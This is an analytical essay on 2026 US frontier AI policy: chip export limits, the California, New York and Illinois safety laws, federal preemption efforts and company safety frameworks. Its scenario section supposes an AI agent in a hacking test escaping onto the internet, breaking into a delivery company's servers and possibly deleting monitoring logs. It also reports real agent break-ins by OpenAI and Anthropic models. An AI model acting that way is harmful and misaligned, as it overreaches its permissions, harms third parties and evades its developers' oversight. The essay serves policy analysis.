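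A former congressman makes a similar case in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). In 1998 he voted to restrict exports of American satellite technology, and foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites with no American parts. He fears the same will happen with chips. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

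Wanting Chinese companies to depend on American suppliers is sensible, but Beijing's policy of self-reliance may limit that dependence whatever Washington offers. The H200 is also good enough to train modern frontier systems, so large sales would have eased the shortage that most holds Chinese developers back.

This weakens the claim that the lead is too fragile to withstand any setback. The administration accepted a risk to the lead for commercial and strategic benefits, and it could accept a much smaller one for safety. But this doesn't prove that safety rules are harmless, because a government can be wrong about chips and right about regulation.

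Since then the policy has become stricter. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives Chinese companies more than a certain amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H200s. Tencent's approved purchase alone was 200 times that amount. Officials will still decide on licences case by case, but the rule has already had some effect. Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, cancelled a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

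Congress may go further. By 4 December its leaders had agreed to attach three measures to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed, as reported by Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way of tracking advanced chips sent abroad.
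- The Match Act would tighten controls on the machines that make chips, including those sold by Dutch and Japanese companies.

The White House opposed an earlier version of the AI Overwatch Act, which a House committee approved 42 to 2 in January. Trump has repeatedly said that China should not have Blackwell chips, so the ban on selling them would mostly write his stated policy into law. Even if the bill passed, officials might still be able to approve sales of the H200, which is a generation behind Blackwell.

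## What state frontier AI laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring some of the precautions that federal policy leaves to companies. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, although SB 315's main duties start a year later. Under all three laws, developers must publish their safety plans, follow them and report certain incidents, but no model has to pass a safety test.

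### California's SB 53

The act, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers anyone who has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A laboratory that had raised billions from investors but had very little revenue would be exempt from these duties.

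The act deals with "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
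- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers the worst accidents and terrorists getting a model's help with a pathogen. It mostly leaves out abuse of power. Mass surveillance would not meet the definition, which also excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

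A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. It must also cover models the developer uses only internally, including the risk that one of them gets around human oversight. The act sets no standards for these measures, so each developer chooses its own thresholds and precautions. The developer can change them if it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

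When a large developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These confidential summaries give one state some of the early warning that the federal government gave up when Trump revoked Biden's order.

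The act protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a superior if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act or poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. The act doesn't protect leaks to the press. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns internally and anonymously.

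Only the attorney general can sue for the act's penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. A large developer can be penalized for failing to publish or report what the act requires, making a misleading statement about its risks, or not following its own framework. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the act's penalties don't apply to them.

### New York's RAISE Act

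New York's legislature first passed a tougher bill, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced most of the text with something close to California's law (compare New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025, with the amending bill, New York State Senate, *S. 8828*).

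| | As first passed | As amended |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Smaller models trained on a frontier model's output | Covered if the computing cost more than $5 million | No special rule |
| Incidents to report | Any of several kinds that showed an increased risk of critical harm, such as a model acting without a user's request | Four narrower kinds, the same as California's |
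| Releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Court orders to stop a violation | Available to the attorney general | Not mentioned |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Some of the changes strengthened the act. They lowered its threshold for harm from at least 100 people to more than 50, which matches California's. They also added the quarterly summaries of internal risks and created an office in the Department of Financial Services to run the act. The office can write rules and charge large developers for its costs, so it should be less exposed to budget cuts than CAISI.

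New York and California require nearly identical safety frameworks. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls them identical, but New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" each one. New York also has a shorter deadline for incident reports, and its maximum penalty rises to $3 million after a first violation. The RAISE Act itself has no whistleblower section.

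### Audits in Illinois and California

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. It uses the same thresholds and the same definition of catastrophic risk as the other two laws, and it has whistleblower protection like California's. Its new requirement is an independent audit. From 1 January 2028, every large developer must hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it has substantially complied with the act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the conditions:

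- The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience with experts in frontier AI safety.
- Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result.
- The auditor must see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes.
- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send a redacted copy to the state.

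The White House Accord also promises outside audits, but the report goes to a committee of the company's own board. An Illinois audit will at least produce a document that outsiders can read. But it measures whether a company has complied with the act, which mostly means following its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could get an excellent report.

Good auditors may be hard to find. Latham & Watkins expects financial auditors to know too little about AI safety, and AI safety researchers to lack auditing experience or the necessary independence. California has started to build the profession with two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 2028 to work out how to recognise "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 requires the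 same agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, anyone selling the audits it covers must register and meet standards of independence, according to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

SB 813's scheme is voluntary, according to a press release from the office of its sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney. The law's text doesn't require developers to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit. A company might still want an audit, because under SB 813 one that meets a recognised standard is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone later sues over harm the system caused. The first Illinois audits are due in 2028, so auditors will probably have started work before California has finished deciding who is qualified.

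| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
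| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who sues for the main penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### A break-in during testing

Suppose that in March 2028, when all three laws are fully in force, a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue is testing an unreleased model's hacking ability by having an AI agent attack a practice network. The agent finds a way onto the internet, breaks into a delivery company's servers and copies its passwords. Nobody is hurt, and the delivery company spends $2 million on repairs.

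The developer may not have to report this to any of the three states. The laws require reports only of a "critical safety incident", and there are four kinds:

1. Someone gains access to the model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

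Nobody touched the weights, and nobody was hurt. On the natural reading of the second kind of incident, $2 million in damage is far too little, so only deception could make the episode reportable. If the agent simply used a connection that its developer had forgotten to close, it deceived nobody. If it also deleted the logs that the developer used to monitor it, the developer would probably have to report it, because the test was of hacking, not deception. But the developer makes the first judgement on whether the episode shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and it has an obvious reason to conclude that it doesn't.

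If the incident does count, the developer has 72 hours to report it to New York's new office, the Illinois attorney general and Illinois's emergency management agency. New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or has enough facts to reasonably believe so. California's Office of Emergency Services must be told within 15 days of the developer discovering the incident. A developer that told none of them would face at most $3 million in combined penalties across the three states for a first violation.

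A developer must report a critical safety incident that puts lives in imminent danger to a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But if an agent broke into a hospital and disabled its computers without deceiving its developer, the incident would seem to count as "critical" only once a patient had come to harm.

The original RAISE Act would have handled the break-in much better. It covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and critical failures of technical controls, if the incident gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. An agent that escapes its test and attacks a stranger's servers very likely gives such evidence. The developer would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, and could have been fined up to $10 million for failing to report. New York's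 new office may be able to fill part of this gap, since it can consider additional reporting requirements by regulation.

Other duties would still apply. If the developer promised in its framework to test dangerous models only on sealed networks, it has broken the framework and could face a fine in each state. If it reassesses the model's risks after the break-in, it may have to include the result in its next quarterly summary, though the laws don't specify whether a test counts as "internal use". If it later says in a report released with the model that its controls have always worked, that could be a materially misleading statement. A safety employee who thought the company was ignoring a serious danger could go to California's attorney general, whether or not the company had to file a report with the state.

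None of this would stop the developer from releasing the model in April. In California it would need to publish a report on the model at or before release, but officials have no power to reject the report. New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) forbids a large developer to operate without a current disclosure statement, but the statement covers the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, not the model's safety. The penalty for not having one is $1,000 a day plus any fees owed. The closest thing to a real barrier would be a rule against the release in the developer's own framework, but the developer could rewrite the framework, release the model, and publish its reasons up to 30 days after the change.

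The original RAISE Act banned unreasonably risky releases, so the attorney general could have asked a court to block the release, and the break-in would have been useful evidence. Removing that power weakened the act more than cutting the fines did.

### The record so far

Only California's law has been in force long enough to have a record, and much of that record is secret. Incident reports, summaries of internal risks and whistleblower reports are all exempt from the state's public records law. The public learns that a company has filed a report only if the company or an official chooses to disclose it. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on incidents, and the attorney general must publish one on whistleblower reports, but both will contain only anonymized, aggregated information. New York's reports are due from 2028.

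Some of this secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how a model escaped could help an attacker. But it also means voters can't tell whether companies in a state with no reported incidents are careful or are failing to report. It is unclear whether SB 53 required developers to report the break-ins they disclosed in 2026, because that depends on details such as whether a model had deceived its developer.

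Published frameworks are easier to check. All five American companies in the Future of Life Institute's index had one, but SB 53 is only partly responsible. The legislature found in 2025 that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them gave consistent or sufficient information. The law's main effect is to make it illegal for a company to drop its framework.

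The first prominent allegation of a breach came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework called for. OpenAI disputed this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. The dispute exposes a weakness in the law: companies write the rules they must follow, and vague rules are harder to enforce against them. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a vague framework, although the vaguest one might not satisfy the requirement to describe each subject.

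### Whether three states can set a national rule

A company could avoid these laws only by giving up some of its largest markets. California alone has nearly 40 million people, and most leading American developers are based there. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three states have "effectively established a de facto national compliance standard". Levi, Ridgway and colleagues call the same laws an "emerging patchwork" in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from another law firm, describes New York's law as one more unique state standard.

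Davis Wright Tremaine is largely right about published documents. A framework on a company's website is as useful to a reader in Texas as to one in California, and a developer is unlikely to assess the same model's risks differently for each state. The state laws differ mostly in deadlines, forms and fees. Latham & Watkins, which advises companies on compliance, expects programmes built for California and New York to need only modest changes for Illinois, apart from its audit requirement.

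The laws have less national reach over models that a company hasn't released. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and Latham & Watkins describes the same limit in Illinois's law. An unreleased model that engineers in San Francisco test on computers in Texas may therefore fall under California's law alone. The break-in described above would then require at most one report, due within 15 days. The threat of losing customers in New York does little to bring unreleased models under New York's law, and the risks from these models matter more as companies use their best AI to build the next one.

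SB 53 makes no exception for foreign developers, but California would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets in the United States, and anyone who has already downloaded a model's open weights can keep using them. A highly capable model can also fall outside the law's definition of a frontier model if its training used no more than 10²⁶ operations. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

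State rules can also disappear more easily than a company's market. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and the Trump administration has been pushing for preemption.

### Disclosure, small fines and secret threats

Critics object that these laws mostly make companies describe what they already do. Brookings presents this as a deliberate first step, in which California requires structured transparency now to gather evidence for later rules. Illinois has already gone further, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes its law as part of a broader shift from companies' own reports to independent verification. The need for evidence is a good reason to start with disclosure, but only if companies must disclose the events that ought to change people's minds. They will not report much of that evidence under a definition that may leave out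 an AI agent's attack on a stranger's servers.

The fines are small relative to revenue. The developer in the example takes in $1 million in less than an hour, and the $30 million maximum in the original RAISE Act would be about a day's revenue. A court finding that a company lied about its safety would also worry customers and investors and could help private plaintiffs, and each violation can bring a separate penalty. But if releasing a model early were worth hundreds of millions of dollars, no fine in these laws would make waiting more profitable. The laws depend on companies caring about their reputations, or on other people acting on what the companies disclose.

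States also know less than the federal government about foreign threats. CAISI can draw on classified information, but a state official who reads a summary of a company's security usually can't know whether a foreign intelligence service is trying to steal that company's weights. An Illinois auditor will have the same problem. This would be a serious objection to a licensing system in which state officials had to decide whether a model was safe enough to release. It matters much less under the present laws, where the developer assesses the danger and the state checks that the developer has a plan and follows it. California can also pass the information it receives to the federal government.

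All three states also allow for a federal system. California's Office of Emergency Services can accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's incident-reporting rule if the federal standard is about as strict or stricter. A company that chooses to follow the federal standard violates California law if it then breaks that standard. Voluntary federal guidance could therefore become binding on companies that opted in, if it were strict enough for California to accept. New York has a similar rule and also requires a copy of each report.

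## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws through Congress, the courts and federal agencies. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no such law, and the administration had made more progress by pressuring individual states than in court.

Under the Constitution, valid federal law overrides state law. Congress can therefore preempt state AI laws with a statute, or give an agency the power to do so by regulation. An executive order can't do it alone, because it is only an instruction to federal officials. A president can tell the Justice Department to sue a state, but a judge decides whether the state's law stands.

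### The failed moratorium

In 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to Trump's main tax and spending bill. The Center for American Progress (2025) points out that, unlike ordinary preemption, a moratorium suspends state laws without requiring a federal standard to replace them. The moratorium would have prevented states from requiring precautions from frontier developers when no federal law required any.

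On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Seventeen Republican governors had asked Congress to drop it, and Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was instrumental in defeating it, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). But the senators were voting on a very broad ban that offered nothing in return, so the result is weak evidence of how they would vote on a narrower bill with federal safety rules. A second attempt to attach preemption to unrelated legislation also failed. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* describes a plan for a third attempt, in a package of bills on children's online safety.

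### Order 14365

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. In the text, published in the Federal Register (2025), he describes "a race with adversaries for supremacy" and argues that American companies can win only if they are "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". He gave federal officials six main tasks:

| Task | Deadline | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department: create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws | 30 days | Created in January 2026 |
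| Commerce Department: publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | 90 days | Still missing in May 2026 |
| Commerce Department: make states on that list ineligible for some broadband money | 90 days | Depends on the list |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC): consider a federal disclosure standard that overrides state ones | 90 days after the list | Stalled in May 2026 |
| FTC: explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that make models alter truthful answers | 90 days | Proposed in July 2026 |
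| White House advisers: recommend legislation | None | Published in March 2026 |

The missing list delayed two of the other tasks. Without it, Commerce couldn't identify the states that should lose broadband money, and the FCC's deadline never started. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* described the situation in May 2026 as clear intent but incomplete execution.

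The money comes from a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme, though the order covers only money not needed to build networks. Trump also told other agencies to consider making grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce its AI laws while it receives the money. That could suspend a state law without a court ruling it invalid. But agencies can attach only the conditions Congress allows, and Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

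The FCC's task is the most direct threat to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which mainly require disclosure. But the FCC regulates communications, and it would have to persuade a court that Congress had also given it power over AI models.

Trump's order exempted state laws on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI, but only from the legislation his advisers were to recommend. It doesn't stop the task force from challenging such laws in court.

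### Three ways to attack a state law in court

The first argument is conflict preemption. A state law gives way if a company can't obey both it and a federal law, or if it obstructs what Congress meant the federal law to do. This argument is hard to use against SB 53 because no federal statute sets safety rules for frontier models.

The second argument relies on the Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts also read it as stopping states from discriminating against that trade or burdening it too heavily, even when Congress has not acted. Critics argue that a California rule for a model sold everywhere effectively regulates Texas too. But in 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the farms were in other states.

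California had lost a similar case in 2012, when the Supreme Court struck down its ban on certain meat sales. The ban in effect told slaughterhouses how to operate, which a federal statute barred states from doing (Bullock 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). Together, the two cases suggest that California's frontier AI law is fairly safe from this kind of challenge until Congress passes a statute that expressly preempts it.

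The third argument comes from the First Amendment, which limits a government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. It is the most natural argument against SB 53, which makes companies publish their safety plans and risk assessments. Courts are usually more willing to let a state require companies to disclose plain facts about a product than opinions, and an assessment of catastrophic risk contains both.

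The closest test so far concerns AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI sued to block it in December 2025. The trial judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, and xAI appealed (Cooper, Weaver et al., 2026, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). The ruling is mildly encouraging for defenders of SB 53, but it was preliminary and concerned a different law.

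### Colorado, Utah and the FTC

The Justice Department used none of these three arguments when it joined a lawsuit against Colorado in April 2026. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covered AI used in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and education. It required developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. xAI had filed the suit on 9 April, with claims under the First Amendment and the Commerce Clause, among others.

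The Justice Department asked to join the case 15 days later, but argued only that the law denied people equal protection. It claimed that the law pushed developers to treat people differently by race or sex to equalize results, and that an exemption for diversity efforts openly allowed discrimination. Cooper and colleagues note that the department did not mention effects on other states in its complaint.

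No court ruled on these claims before Colorado changed the law. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The administration got much of what it wanted, but the lawsuit may not have been decisive. Polis had reservations about the original law from the start, and the Carnegie Endowment had reported by September 2025 that Colorado's leaders were considering revisions.

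The equal protection argument would be of little use against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which don't regulate discrimination. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reviews the first year of the federal campaign and mentions no federal suit over either law, though it isn't presented as a complete list of cases. In late November, it was still unclear whether the task force would win any court ruling before Congress acted.

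Utah is a better example of federal pressure on a frontier safety law. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a bill much like SB 53, and it cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The letter had no legal force, but the bill died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) also reports that Fiefia then unseated a Republican state senator in a June primary, with 69.5% of the vote, and plans to bring the bill back.

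The FTC acted last, on 1 July 2026, almost four months after Trump's deadline. Its commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The commissioners argued that federal law implicitly preempts a law like Colorado's where the two conflict, although Colorado had replaced that law seven weeks earlier. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

A policy statement explains how an agency interprets the law, but judges can disagree. The FTC's argument also hardly applies to SB 53, which doesn't require a model to change its answers. Like the FTC Act, SB 53 prohibits deception, in its case by forbidding developers to mislead the public about catastrophic risks.

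### Four plans for a federal law

On 20 March 2026, the White House sent Congress a four-page framework asking it to stop states from regulating AI development and from penalizing developers when someone else uses their product unlawfully. According to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026), states would keep some powers, including general laws against fraud, protection of children and decisions about where data centres go.

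Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, then negotiated the Great American AI Act and released it as a discussion draft in June. They later split it into separate bills. The one on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), was introduced on 23 July. Trahan published an outline of a revised version on 19 November.

| Plan | What states would lose | Federal safety rules in return | Stage |
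|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework (March) | Power to regulate AI development | Reliance on existing agencies | Recommendation |
| Great American AI Act (June) | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model, for three years | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits every six months | Discussion draft, since split up |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Duties on developers about catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, with no end date | Safety frameworks, incident reports, annual audits, continuing assessment of the largest developers, emergency orders | In committee |
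| Trahan's revision (November) | Only laws weaker than the federal one | Much the same, with wider incident reporting | Outline only |

The June draft would have affected many more laws than the three on frontier models. Trahan's office described those three as "federalized", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock, who researches the legal side of AI risk, expects courts to consider a state law's effects as well as its wording. A law would probably be preempted if a company could obey it only by changing how it trains a model. He thinks such laws would include a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and possibly many states' rules on chatbots for children.

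The FRONTIER Act is narrower. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the laws the bill targets, and states could still protect children and regulate how businesses use AI. In return, it would require more of developers than the state laws do. The bill's text (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if no one is hurt. If an AI agent broke out of a test and into a delivery company's servers, that would probably qualify, but it might fall outside all three state laws.

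The bill also covers some companies that SB 53's main duties miss. A developer that had spent $1 billion on AI over three years would count as "large" with only $50 million in revenue over that period, so a well-funded laboratory with modest sales would have to publish a framework. The largest developers would have to hire a federally licensed organisation to assess whether their precautions were adequate, whereas Illinois's auditors mainly check whether a company has followed its own plan.

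If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use. This would be the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model for that reason. The government would have to give its reasons, and the company could ask for a hearing. That is a clear improvement on the unexplained letter that took Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026. But the first order could last up to 45 days, during which courts could hear only constitutional objections.

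Trahan's revision would keep state laws that are stricter than the federal one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that the revision would also add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not endorsed the changes, and Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

### An audit rule under a ceiling and a floor

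The July bill uses ceiling preemption, in which a federal rule bars states from setting stricter ones. Trahan's revision uses floor preemption, in which a federal minimum overrides weaker state rules but leaves stricter ones in place.

Suppose Congress requires a yearly audit of every large developer, and Illinois requires one every six months. A developer with $1 billion in annual revenue passes its audit in January, then in February quietly drops a safeguard it promised in its framework. If the federal requirement is a ceiling, Illinois can't enforce its rule, and the next audit is the following January. If the federal requirement is a floor, the Illinois rule stands, and an auditor could discover the change in July.

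If Illinois instead required an audit every two years, the federal rule would prevail under either a ceiling or a floor, and the developer would still be audited every year. The two systems produce different results only when a state's rule is stricter than the federal one.

A floor is harder to apply when neither rule is plainly stricter. Illinois might require two audits a year that check only documents, while federal law might require one that also tests the models. Congress would have to say who decides which rule protects people better, or companies and states would fight about it in court. A company could usually avoid the problem by following both rules, but that would cost more than following one.

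### One national standard or many

Supporters of a single standard worry about competition with China. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes Representative Erin Houchin's warning that the country should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China". Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, says that inconsistent rules hurt small businesses most. His example is laws that require websites to check users' ages but restrict the personal data they need to do it. That is a real problem for websites, but the main duties in the frontier laws apply only to a few very large companies. The Carnegie Endowment also found in 2025 that the feared chaos of conflicting state rules had not happened.

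Bullock gives a better reason for federal rules. Dangerous AI may soon require complicated regulation, and only the federal government has the staff and expertise for it. An agency can't acquire them in a few months, so it should start now. The June draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year, more than six times its present budget, and the power to write detailed rules. He points to xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare, general framework. California has no realistic way to demand a better one, but a federal agency could if it had the power to set minimum standards.

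He makes a similar point about auditors. Illinois lets companies choose and pay their auditors, which rewards auditors who cause the least trouble. SB 315 doesn't expressly authorize the state to write rules against this. A federal agency could license auditors and withdraw the licences of lax ones.

The main argument for state authority is that states act when Congress doesn't. At a debate on federal preemption, Fiefia, a state lawmaker, said of the proposed three-year bar on state laws, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states kept their powers over fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. In June he and 202 other state lawmakers, from 42 states, warned Congress that technology companies would use a three-year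 bar to challenge all kinds of state measures in court.

Governors are divided. Polis, a Democrat, shared the industry's concern about a patchwork of state laws, while the 17 Republicans who opposed the moratorium wanted to keep their states' powers. Connecticut's Ned Lamont signed a broad AI law in 2026, although CCIA had asked him to veto it. The governors of California, New York and Illinois signed their states' frontier AI laws.

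EPIC's director, Alan Butler, suggests that Congress copy the strongest state protections. Companies would then have little reason to complain about differences between states, and courts could settle any remaining direct conflicts. The Center for American Progress notes that the Clean Air Act works on a related principle, setting a federal baseline and leaving states room to go further. Trahan's revision comes closest to this approach, but industry may see little benefit in a national standard that any state can exceed.

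### When preemption makes an American lead less safe

Preemption that removes state safety rules without replacing them clearly weakens the case for an American lead. Companies could still choose to use some of the lead to work on safety, but no law would require even the modest precautions now required. The 2025 moratorium would have had this effect, and so would a court ruling that struck down SB 53 on First Amendment grounds. The White House framework comes close, since it would end state regulation of AI development while relying on agencies that have no general power over frontier models.

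Bullock considers the June draft the best federal plan for frontier safety yet proposed, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written. He worries mainly that it would block laws states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, when models will be more dangerous and voters may demand more regulation. He would accept what he calls one-to-one preemption, in which Congress displaces state rules on audits, disclosure and incident reports only by enacting strong federal rules on the same subjects.

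The FRONTIER Act nearly meets that test. If the Commerce Department enforced it well, it would probably reduce accident risk more than the three state laws do, even with a ceiling on state rules. But the department could raise the revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, which would release companies from their federal duties while leaving the ban on state rules in place. The Act would also stop states from requiring reports of incidents involving any AI model, although only frontier developers would have to report to the federal government.

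A federal ceiling therefore makes safety depend heavily on the officials in charge, and Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. State attorneys general who opted in could enforce the federal rules if federal officials lost interest in enforcing them, but they couldn't replace rules that had become too weak.

A federal floor would avoid most of these problems. If the Commerce Department neglected its duties or loosened its rules, California could still enforce stricter ones. A floor would also keep a second source of power over the companies, which matters if the danger is that the federal government itself abuses its power. It would duplicate some work, but for companies of this size that is unlikely to reduce the American lead much.

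None of the three speakers at the debate Keith reported expected a comprehensive federal AI law within a year. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts they will struggle to legislate on AI, partly because Trump has objected to anything that might hinder the industry. He could veto a bill that set minimum standards for states to build on, and Democrats could block one that barred states from exceeding weak federal standards. A deadlock would leave in place both the state laws and the task force Trump created to challenge them.

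## How far companies' own safety work fills the gap

The leading American AI developers do a lot of safety work that no law requires. People who trust an American lead can argue that federal policy matters less than it seems, because these companies test their models and hold back dangerous ones whatever Washington does. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic stopped parts of their training for weeks, but they did so after their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, and they decided for themselves when it was safe to start again.

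### How a safety framework works

Most safety frameworks follow the same steps:

1. The developer sets a capability threshold, such as being able to break into well-defended computer systems without human help.
2. It tests each new model to see whether it has crossed the threshold.
3. If the model has crossed it, the developer adds safeguards, such as filters on what users can ask or tighter protection against theft.
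4. Senior staff decide whether the safeguards are good enough to go on training the model or to release it.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI's ability to improve itself, with two thresholds for each. A model reaches "High" if it could make known routes to severe harm much easier, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development because they might do serious damage before release.

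OpenAI's rating of its models' hacking ability rose from High to Critical in about seven months. In February 2026 the company treated its coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that a new model, GPT-6 Astra, was Critical, and Reuters reported that it had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. According to Axios, only a small group of testers was to get the model's full abilities.

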